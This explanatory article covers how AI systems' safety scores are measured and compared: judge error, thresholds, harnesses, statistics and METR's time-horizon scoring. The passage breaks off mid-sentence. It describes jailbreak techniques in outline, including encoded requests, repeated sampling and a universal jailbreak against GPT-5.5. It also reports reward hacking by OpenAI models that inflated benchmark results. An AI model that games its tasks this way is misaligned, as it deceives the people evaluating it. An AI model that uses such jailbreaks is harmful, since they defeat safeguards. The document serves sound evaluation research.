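# Comparing the Safety of Different AI Systems and Applications

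## What is compared when AI systems are compared on safety

Comparing AI systems on safety means asking which does less harm, or is less likely to, under stated conditions. Most of these systems are language models and the products built around them: assistants that answer questions, and agents that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Companies, government institutes and independent testers usually measure safety by sending the systems risky requests and calculating the unsafe rate, which is the share of responses that a judge scores as unsafe. Evidence also comes from trials with human users, accident records and documents that companies publish.

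AI safety research has no common unit for comparing systems. Road-safety researchers can count crashes per million miles, and a mile is the same length for every car. An AI system's unsafe rate is the share of test requests that it responds to unsafely, so it depends on which requests the tester chose.

### Two assistants, two percentages

In a hypothetical example, the maker of assistant A reports an unsafe rate of 3%, and the maker of assistant B reports 8%. A looks much safer based on these figures.

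However, each maker wrote its own test. Suppose each test contains 1,000 requests, some plain and some disguised. Plain requests ask outright for something harmful, while disguised ones ask for the same thing using a story or a false job title. A's maker used 900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones, and B's maker used 500 of each.

| | Unsafe on plain requests | Unsafe on disguised requests | Rate on A's test | Rate on B's test |
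|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1% | 21% | 3% | 11% |
| Assistant B | 1% | 15% | 2.4% | 8% |

System B matches system A on plain requests and does better on disguised ones, so it beats A on either test. A's published failure rate is lower only because A's developer used an easier test.

The cut-off, the lowest score at which a response counts as unsafe, can produce the same reversal even when the test items are identical. Suppose instead that both makers used the same 1,000 requests and the same judge, who rates every response from 0 (harmless) to 10 (gravely harmful). A's maker counts responses as unsafe from 8 upwards, and B's maker from 5 upwards. Thirty of A's responses score 8 or more and another 90 score between 5 and 7, so A's unsafe rate is 3% with the cut-off at 8 and 12% with the cut-off at 5. B has 20 responses in the higher range and 60 in the lower, so its rates are 2%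 and 8%. B does better at either cut-off, but it looks worse in the published figures, which are 3% for A and 8% for B because each maker used its own cut-off.

The number of unsafe responses a system produces in use also depends on its users. Suppose A is a free public chatbot, where one message in 100 resembles the risky requests in the test, and B works inside an accounting firm, where one message in 10,000 does. If the published rates of 3% for A and 8% for B hold in use, a million messages to A yield 300 unsafe responses (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03), and a million messages to B yield 8 (1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.08). B's count is lower almost entirely because its users send fewer risky requests. An accountant choosing between the two should not favor B for its record, because A would produce only 3 unsafe responses per million messages in the same office.

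Published scores for real models raise the same difficulty, even when the tests share a name. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, has a page for OpenAI's GPT-5 that lists the scores different organisations have reported for it on the same benchmark (a fixed, reusable test set) and shows how far they diverge. The page also counts results from the developer and from outsiders separately. Outside testing still leaves open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence, as Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* when Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with independent evaluators in autumn 2026.

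### The parts of a safety test

A tester sends a system a set of items, each a question, request or task. A judge decides whether each response is unsafe, and the tester combines the verdicts into a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process for jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a system complies when it should refuse. A system L with settings φ receives a prompt P and returns the response R = L(P; φ). The judge J looks at R and P together and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The average of these values is the attack success rate. With ordinary requests instead of attacks, the same calculation gives an unsafe rate.

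Each symbol covers several choices. An attacker may add a suffix to P that tells the system how to begin its answer, or encode the whole request as a string of letters and digits. The settings φ include the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see) and the temperature, which controls how random the wording of a response is.

A tester runs the model on each test item through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. Seemingly minor details of this setup can affect the results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows shorter inputs or stores the model's numbers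 at lower precision. Responses can also vary from run to run, even at temperature zero. The guide deals mainly with capability tests and does not cover attacks on safeguards, but testers who measure unsafe responses use the same kind of harness.

A chatbot's response is a piece of text, but an agent's may be a long series of actions, and the judge then has to decide whether a harmful step counts if the agent later undid it. Testers also often draw several responses to the same item, and how they combine them changes what the score means. If assistant A has an independent 3% chance of an unsafe response on each try, a report could accurately give its failure rate as 3%, the chance on a single try, or as about 26%, the chance of at least one unsafe response in ten tries.

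The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. Together with its instructions, rubric (the written criteria for each grade) and scale, it forms the scorer. Testers want to know whether a response really breaches the policy or law in question, and the judge's verdict is often a poor proxy for that, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to check automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also advises evaluators who compare models to always apply the same criteria and graders to all of them, but accepts that different models may sometimes need different prompts, since a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model can do.

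A model is the trained network alone. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and other software, as a tester or user encounters it. People in the field often say "model" for both, which causes confusion. A company may publish figures for the bare model and then sell it behind a filter that blocks many dangerous requests, or publish figures for the filtered product while other firms build on the bare model. If A's 3% was measured with a filter and B's 8% without one, the two percentages describe different kinds of thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) avoids this ambiguity in one of its testing programmes by calling what it tests an "application", meaning a system based on generative AI.

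### Test sets, thresholds and contexts

The comparison of A and B depended on differences in test sets, thresholds and deployment contexts. Most disputes over published safety scores arise from one or more of these differences.

Test sets differ in subject, language, difficulty and the share of items designed to deceive. On a test that is too easy, every system scores close to perfect, which hides the differences between them. If a developer trained its model on the test items or very similar ones, the model's score will overstate how well it will do on new items.

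"Threshold" has two meanings that are easily confused. A cut-off applies to a single response or request. For example, a filter might block any request that it rates above 0.7 for danger, and lowering that number stops more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. A risk threshold applies to the whole model or system. It is a level of capability or expected harm at which a company or a law requires action, such as stronger security or a delayed release. Changing the cut-off immediately changes the unsafe rate, while changing a risk threshold leaves every score the same and affects only what action is required. Two companies can therefore each report that a model is "below the threshold" and mean quite different levels of danger.

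Deployment context covers who uses a system, for what, and with what power to act. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides safety evaluations on this basis. Some examine only a model's outputs, for example whether it can supply a correct laboratory protocol. Others examine what happens when people use the model, for example whether the protocol brings a would-be attacker closer to success. CSET cites an experiment on planning biological attacks, published by the research organisation RAND in January 2024, in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than their access to a language model. The models of that time are long out of date, but comparison is still difficult because two research teams that recruit different volunteers can get different results from the same model.

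Requirements and evaluation methods also vary significantly between applications, as NIST (2026) observed when it announced a new assessment framework in August 2026. For example, a tutor for ten-year-olds and a tool for hospital pharmacists may run on the same model, but an answer about lethal doses that counts as a failure in the tutor may be correct in the pharmacists' tool.

### Reading the numbers

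A score from a limited number of items is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how much the chance selection of items might have affected it. If a tester repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate. If the makers of A and B had used only 100 items each and found 3 and 8 unsafe responses, chance could plausibly explain the gap. The intervals would be 1.0–8.5% for A and 4.1–15.0% for B using Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions. With 1,000 items each and the same percentages, the intervals would narrow to 2.1–4.3% and 6.5–9.8%, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

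The width also depends on whether the tester wants a model's score on the exact items in a test set or the score it would get across all items of that kind. NIST has developed a statistical method for estimating the broader score and tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The two scores may differ and need separate calculation, according to an account of the method by ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting.

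A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures what its users claim it does. Chouldechova and colleagues base their formal conditions for comparing two rates on this distinction. They give the deliberately silly example of a tester who defines an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on every verdict, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

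Real failures of validity are harder to spot. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) asks the reader to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but someone who answers the second by elimination may be unable to answer the first. Similarly, a model's high score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology is weak evidence that the model could help someone in a laboratory. Adding more multiple-choice questions would narrow the confidence interval around the score but would not fix this weakness.

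Readers who care more about the order of the systems than the size of the differences between them can use a rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose one test ranks five systems V, W, X, Y, Z, from safest to least safe, and another ranks them W, V, X, Z, Y. The tests disagree about which system is safest, which is what matters most to a buyer who will purchase only one, but the usual formula (Spearman's) still gives a high correlation of 0.8.

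Rankings can also shift with the property measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators, including resistance to repeated attacks, protection of privacy and openness to audit. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, do better than all four company-controlled models on resistance to repeated attacks, but the governance scores follow a different pattern. The evidence is thin, since the table mixes results from many sources and 13 of its 70 entries are estimates, but it illustrates why a claim that one model is "the safest" needs to specify the property measured.

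### Who needs a comparison, and for what

The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Buyers like these are choosing a product for a known purpose, so they need a ranking of whole systems, including filters, on requests like those their staff or customers will send. A ranking of models alone, tested on other kinds of requests, may lead them to choose the wrong product.

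A developer deciding whether to release a new version mostly compares it with the old one. This is the easiest case, because the same team controls the test items, the harness and the judge for both. The developer still has to choose how to summarise the results. The International Network suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for judging risk, and a new version can improve on average while its worst-case results get worse.

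A regulator who sets a minimum safety standard has to fix a level that every system must meet, because even the best of five systems may be dangerous. Every company has to face the same test for that level to mean anything. Demand for mandatory AI audits is growing, and California and dozens of countries want them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Outsiders also need to see the test to check its results, and in the United States they may not be able to. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the government had no plans to publish its framework for vetting leading models before release.

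Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under the September accord behind the pledge, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an auditor assesses whether a company's own controls are working. Two clean audits would therefore show that each company's controls work, but not which company's models are safer. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually give their auditors common criteria.

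## When two safety scores can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a theory of when two attack success rates can be compared, and most of it also applies to unsafe rates. They distinguish three claims that people draw from the same two rates. Suppose attackers achieve 65% of their harmful goals against one assistant and 40% against another. "The first assistant gave way more often in this test" is a descriptive claim, which the results establish. "The first assistant would give way more often on other goals of this kind" is an inferential claim, because it extends beyond the goals in the test. "The first assistant is less safe" is an evaluative claim, which is sound only if the inferential claim holds and giving way on such goals is a good sign of being unsafe.

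Medicine uses the same steps. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment, those figures describe the people in the trial. Doctors who recommend the drug are inferring how future patients will fare and judging that longer survival outweighs any side effects and costs. Statisticians call the observed 65% an estimate. The estimand is the three-year survival rate among all patients who might take the drug.

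An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn at random from some range of goals. To define this probability, a tester has to state which responses count as a success, which goals are in the range and how common each is, what resources the attacker has, and how several tries at one goal combine into a single result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

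Their theory has two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two estimands. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails this condition, because more patients are alive after two years than after three whatever the drug does, and a larger trial would not change that. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each score must accurately measure its estimand.

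Comparing two scores for the same system can also be incoherent. A report may say that a model is weaker on hate speech than on adult content even though nobody has checked that the two sets of requests are equally hard. If both sets reflect what real users ask, the comparison makes sense, because it shows which failure is more common in use.

### 392 tries against one

One published study compared a new attack method with an established one on the same model. It reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the established one, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were measured differently. For each goal, the new method collected 392 responses, a scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge evaluated only that one. The established method gave the judge one response per goal. In effect, 0.89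 estimates the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while 0.31 estimates the chance of success in a single try.

The earlier rise from 3% on one try to 26% over ten follows from a general formula. Let p be the chance that one try at a goal succeeds, so that 1 − p is the chance that it fails. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is

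1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and the attacker gets K = 392 tries, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The same goal is therefore almost certain to count as a success for the attacker under the 392-try rule, but has only a 1% chance of counting as one under the one-try rule.

A reader also cannot convert a published single-try success rate into a success rate over many tries, or the reverse. Attacks on one model might succeed on every try for 20 goals out of 100 and never for the other 80, while attacks on a second model succeed on a fifth of tries at every goal. Both models have a single-try rate of 0.20. But the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries is still 0.20 for the first model and nearly 1 for the second. Similarly, when Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, single-try success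 stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but success in at least one of 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's responses more varied.

They also repeated unaltered requests 50 times each on a smaller version of the model, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of goals. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though a different judge scored those results. Much of the apparent success of clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

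The many-try figure suits an attacker who can retry freely, and the single-try figure suits one who gets locked out after a failure. But comparing the two methods requires scoring both by the same rule, and testers can rarely recalculate the scores afterwards unless they kept the result of every try.

### When the judge errs more on one system

Scores with matching estimands can still be poor measurements, sometimes because the test items are flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a published test set presented as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two.

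The judge is another source of error, and here the size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Three quantities are involved:

- a is the true unsafe rate, the share of responses that really are unsafe.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe responses that the judge flags by mistake.

Unsafe responses make up a fraction a of the total, and the judge flags a share TPR of them. Safe responses make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives

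expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally unsafe systems (a = 0.5 for both) and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected scores still differ, at 0.46 and 0.60. The table lists error rates that produce these scores for the two systems, here called C and D.

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | True unsafe rate | Expected score |
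|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System D | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge flags D's responses more readily, so it catches more of the unsafe ones but also wrongly flags more of the safe ones. These two effects cancel in the accuracy figure but not in the score. A confidence interval does not reveal the error either. With 1,000 items per system, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.10 to 0.18, so a routine significance test would find a significant difference where there is none.

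Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe habits for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Rescoring the same responses with a second judge may expose this uneven error, but the second judge could share the first one's bias.

### What it costs to correct the score

A tester who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

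a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For C this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for D it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, so the false gap disappears. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction assumes that TPR is larger than FPR (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), so the judge must do better than guessing.

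In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance. People have to label a sample of responses by hand, and the uncertainty in that sample passes into the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance, which in the notation used here is approximately

[ score × (1 − score) / n + (1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + a² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

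where n is the number of test items and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses that people have labelled. Running more items is cheap and shrinks the first term. Only human labour shrinks the other two, and the division at the end magnifies everything when the judge is weak.

For system D, 100 labelled responses of each kind give a corrected rate of 0.50 ± 0.09, even with unlimited test items. Narrowing that to ± 0.05 takes about 640 labels. Lee and colleagues need only about 200 labels for an interval less than 0.1 wide when a judge with the same error rates reports a rate of 0.30. That case is easier because the corrected rate is zero, so the interval can only extend upward. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then devoting the remaining effort to whichever kind of response contributes more uncertainty.

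A comparison needs labels for both systems. With 200 labels each for C and D, the corrected difference is 0 ± 0.13. The correction removes the false gap, but a study of this size could easily miss a real gap of ten points.

Estimating the judge's error rates once and applying them to both systems saves money, but it can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with a known answer key. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other according to the key. Two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and the correction amplified this mismatch by dividing by a small TPR − FPR.

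Separate corrections doubled the labelling and produced intervals too wide to use, including one from −0.64 to +0.53. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, gave the correct direction but estimated the lead at about 14 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report TPR − FPR for each model, with a confidence interval, and to weaken their claims when that value is low or differs between models.

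A judge's error rates may also differ between the labelled sample and the test itself. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, report that their judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, even a perfectly safe system would score 37.9%, and no system could score lower. The average scores were 11.1% without attacks and 18.7% with them, and correcting them for the judge's errors gives impossible rates of −59% and −42%. At least one of the error rates must have been different on the benchmark's own responses. The labelled sample came from only 15 underlying prompts, while the benchmark used 264. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They still consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another, but accept that its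 errors may not cancel in every comparison.

The correction does not help when the judge flags nothing. A score of 0% could come from a safe system or from a judge that misses every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction-handling agents, concludes that no one can put a limit on the true failure rate from such a score without human labels.

### Measurement invariance

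Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and mental traits, has a general name for what went wrong with C and D. A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way for every group that takes it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

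Here X is the score, ξ is the underlying trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. People with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. If the trait is strictness in refusing harmful requests, two equally strict systems should have the same chance of getting any given score.

When X is the judge's verdict and ξ is whether a response is actually unsafe, invariance requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR for every system. Invariance also requires each item to measure the same thing in every system. Suppose a tester encodes a harmful request as a string of letters and digits. One model decodes it and refuses, while a weaker model cannot read it and replies with nonsense. A perfect judge marks both responses safe, even though the item measured strictness in the first model and reading ability in the second. Correcting for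 judge error cannot fix this.

Psychometricians often model the score on an item as X = c + λξ + ε, where c is a starting level, ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and ε is noise. One weaker version of the requirement, metric invariance, requires λ to be the same for every group but lets c differ. A tester could then compare how much two developers' systems had improved between versions, but could not say which system was stricter.

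Sühr and colleagues argue that we cannot assume invariance even between language models, because developers train them on different data. Their example is MMLU, a general knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra legal training raises a model's average score without making it generally more intelligent. Similarly, a safety test with many requests about weapons and few about self-harm would favour a developer who had concentrated on requests about weapons.

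Checks for invariance are still rare in this field. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found no earlier systematic work on whether language-model benchmarks measure the same thing in different languages. One way to look for items that work differently from one language to another is to use item response models, which estimate a trait from the pattern of answers to many items.

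### Whether the conditions are too strict

Many practitioners would say that all this asks too much, because a judge that scores every system by the same rules treats them all alike. *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems remove secrets from documents, defends its rankings in this way. The argument is correct if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. Subtracting one expected score from the other then gives

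difference in scores = (TPR − FPR) × difference in true rates

so the gap shrinks but the order survives. The RedacBench judge made errors on only 1.45% of one kind of case and 2.62% of the other, which leaves little room for a false gap of any size.

Some evidence supports the practitioners' view even when the judges are less accurate. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that judges disagreed mostly about the absolute level of scores, and that this disagreement cancelled out in the differences between systems. Changing the auditor, the model that questions the systems under test, did alter the comparison. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that when researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking hardly did. They add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and competing companies train their models on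 different data.

The objection also rests on a stronger claim than Chouldechova and colleagues make. They present their two conditions as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but call only comparable estimands necessary. They exempt attack testing that aims to find vulnerabilities without counting them, since one working attack proves that a weakness exists. They also don't require identical procedures. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French in Canada requires one definition but different test items for each language.

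A tester can ask whether differences in judge error could plausibly explain the gap between two scores. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had people label 600 responses from four models and found that their judge missed 24.7% of the unsafe responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those from Grok 4.3. Miss rates this similar would barely affect a comparison of the two models. For GPT-5.5, labellers first marked five responses as unsafe, all of which the judge had missed, but a blind second review reclassified all five as safe. That left no unsafe responses from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 with which to measure the judge's miss rate. Timm and colleagues conclude that judge error does not affect their relative comparisons, but for those two models the evidence is only that none of the 100 labelled responses from each was confirmed unsafe.

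Small gaps between fairly safe systems need more care. Suppose assistants A and B from the earlier example, with published unsafe rates of 3% and 8%, had been tested on the same items and scored by the same judge. If 1% of each assistant's responses were really unsafe and the judge caught 90% of those, false positive rates of 2.1% for A and 7.2% for B would produce the published figures. Safe responses are plentiful, though, and labelling about 300 from each assistant would usually reveal a difference that large in false positive rates.

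## How to design and analyse a side-by-side test

A tester who runs both systems can use the same items and judge for each and count repeated tries the same way, which removes many of the mismatches between published scores. Choosing the harness is harder. Some testers run every system under identical conditions, while others look for the set-up in which each system does best.

### Identical conditions or the best set-up for each

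If two systems are tested with the same tasks, tools, budget and scoring, a difference between their scores should come from the systems and not from how they were measured. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives this as the reason for using standardised harnesses in comparisons.

The argument for separate set-ups is that the same harness can suit one model and hamper another. During a long task, an agent may build up more text than its model can take in at once. Some harnesses handle this with compaction, which keeps the parts of the record that matter for the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Testing every model without compaction would underestimate any model that depends on it, and in a test for dangerous abilities this makes the model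 look safer than it is. OpenAI calls avoidable underestimation of this kind a measurement failure.

OpenAI's answer is to match the set-up to the claim that the tester wants to make.

| Claim | Set-up | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| System A can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget for A | Why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
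| System A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed group of harnesses chosen in advance | The harness, the cost and the known limitations |
| System A's safeguards hold up against attack | The strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question | The safeguards tested, the attack method and the effort allowed |

A tester may still compare two systems in different, optimised harnesses, but OpenAI wants the report to say so. Using a fixed group of harnesses is a compromise. Suppose system A completes 50% of tasks in one harness and 40% in another, while B completes 45% and 55%. A tester who used only the first harness would conclude that A is better. Using both shows that the ranking depends on the harness, and that B's best result is higher than A's.

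The choice of shared harness can matter a good deal. OpenAI cites a case in which switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, changed both the scores and the costs on an existing agent benchmark. OpenAI suggests using its own open-source Codex CLI for coding agents, but a rival could reasonably object that this harness may favour OpenAI's models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to score every model the same way, but it likewise lets the choice of prompts depend on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to know how models respond to one particular prompt should hold the prompt and settings constant, while those who want to know what each model can do should adapt them to the model. The Network completed this guidance in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and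 open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Many safety comparisons try to measure how often a system misbehaves, but neither document covers this in much depth. The Network leaves out tests of agents and of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and OpenAI says that testers need more work on how harnesses affect propensity. In a capability test, the "best set-up" is the one with the highest score, but in a safety test it could mean either the set-up that provokes the worst behaviour, which an attacker would look for, or the one that a careful customer would install. When a buyer is choosing a product, the Network's general advice to imitate the conditions of real use favours the customer's set-up.

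NIST covers the same ground in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It released an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The Network's July guidance still links to the draft. NIST has meanwhile moved on to human trials, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separate draft that is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

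The AI 800-2 draft lists four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles conflict, since optimising for each model costs money and makes conditions less alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add reliability as a fifth. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent, given the same task under the same conditions, often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. They used five runs per task, and they object to NIST treating the number of runs as mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

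### Tuning without flattering the result

Testers who optimise the set-up for each system and keep the best score will tend to overstate that score, and the more set-ups they try, the more they will overstate it. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on a model, and each prompt's score has a standard error of five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, because the tester picked the prompt that scored highest by chance. An equally good model on which the tester tried only two prompts would gain about 2.8 points, so it would look worse.

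The remedy is to tune on some items and report results on others. The International Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for free exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It says the tester should not look at those last items until the tuning is finished. With a set of 500 items, this split would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, too few for a safety comparison to separate systems that seldom fail. The Network accepts that a tester with a large set can tune on a smaller share of it.

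A tester who spends two weeks learning to attack one system and two days on another will probably find more weaknesses in the first. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the pattern and preserved it from one turn to the next. This is strong evidence about GPT-5.5, but it would be unfair to compare the result with that of a model that had faced only a standard list of attack prompts. To compare the two fairly, the experts would need to spend similar time and money on each and write down the limit before they start.

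### How much the conditions matter

The budget alone can change a result substantially. In a cyber range test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that a score like this describes performance under one harness and budget, and that testers should call it a lower bound on what the model can do. Two models that score the same at 10 million tokens may score very differently at 100 million if only one makes good use of the extra budget.

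OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when testers measure repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, independently of earlier attempts, an attacker will spend $250 on average for one success. The attacker may easily be able to afford this, even though the success rate is low.

Scoring decisions can matter even more than budgets. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, summarises each agent with a 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. They then fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, which can be written as

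P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h the probability is one half. With β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on a two-hour task one time in three. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, mostly with one shared harness, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

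METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the intended work. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The gap was much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The larger figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

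A fair comparison needs the same rule on cheating for every model, but even a shared rule affects some models more than others. Counting cheats as failures may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting them as successes rewards behaviour that a safety tester would want to penalise. Publishing the scores under both rules, with the number of disputed runs, lets readers see how much the results depend on that choice.

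### Why METR re-ran its models

A shared set-up has to stay the same over time as well as across systems, which is hard when the systems improve quickly. By early 2026 METR's original tasks were too short for the best agents. METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy shortcuts. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

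When METR introduced a new task suite, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on it, and each model's estimate shifted somewhat. Had METR tested only new models on the new tasks, nobody could have separated the effect of better models from the effect of changing the test. OpenAI cites METR's approach as a good use of a fixed set-up for this reason.

Testers also have to analyse every system's results in the same way. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less. A chart that mixed corrected and uncorrected figures would have shown the wrong rate of progress. METR notes that such choices matter more as its task suite saturates, because a model that succeeds at nearly every task leaves few failures to help locate the curve. Even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated within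 weeks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

### Analysing the results in pairs

A well-designed test is wasted if the tester analyses the results badly, and many testers skip the analysis. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the flaws that audits have often found in widely used agent benchmarks.

Suppose assistants A and B answer the same 500 items, and the same judge grades their responses. A responds unsafely to 45 items (9%) and B to 60 (12%). These counts include 35 items to which both respond unsafely.

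| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| A safe | 25 | 430 | 455 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The usual calculation treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of items. The standard error of the 3-point gap is then

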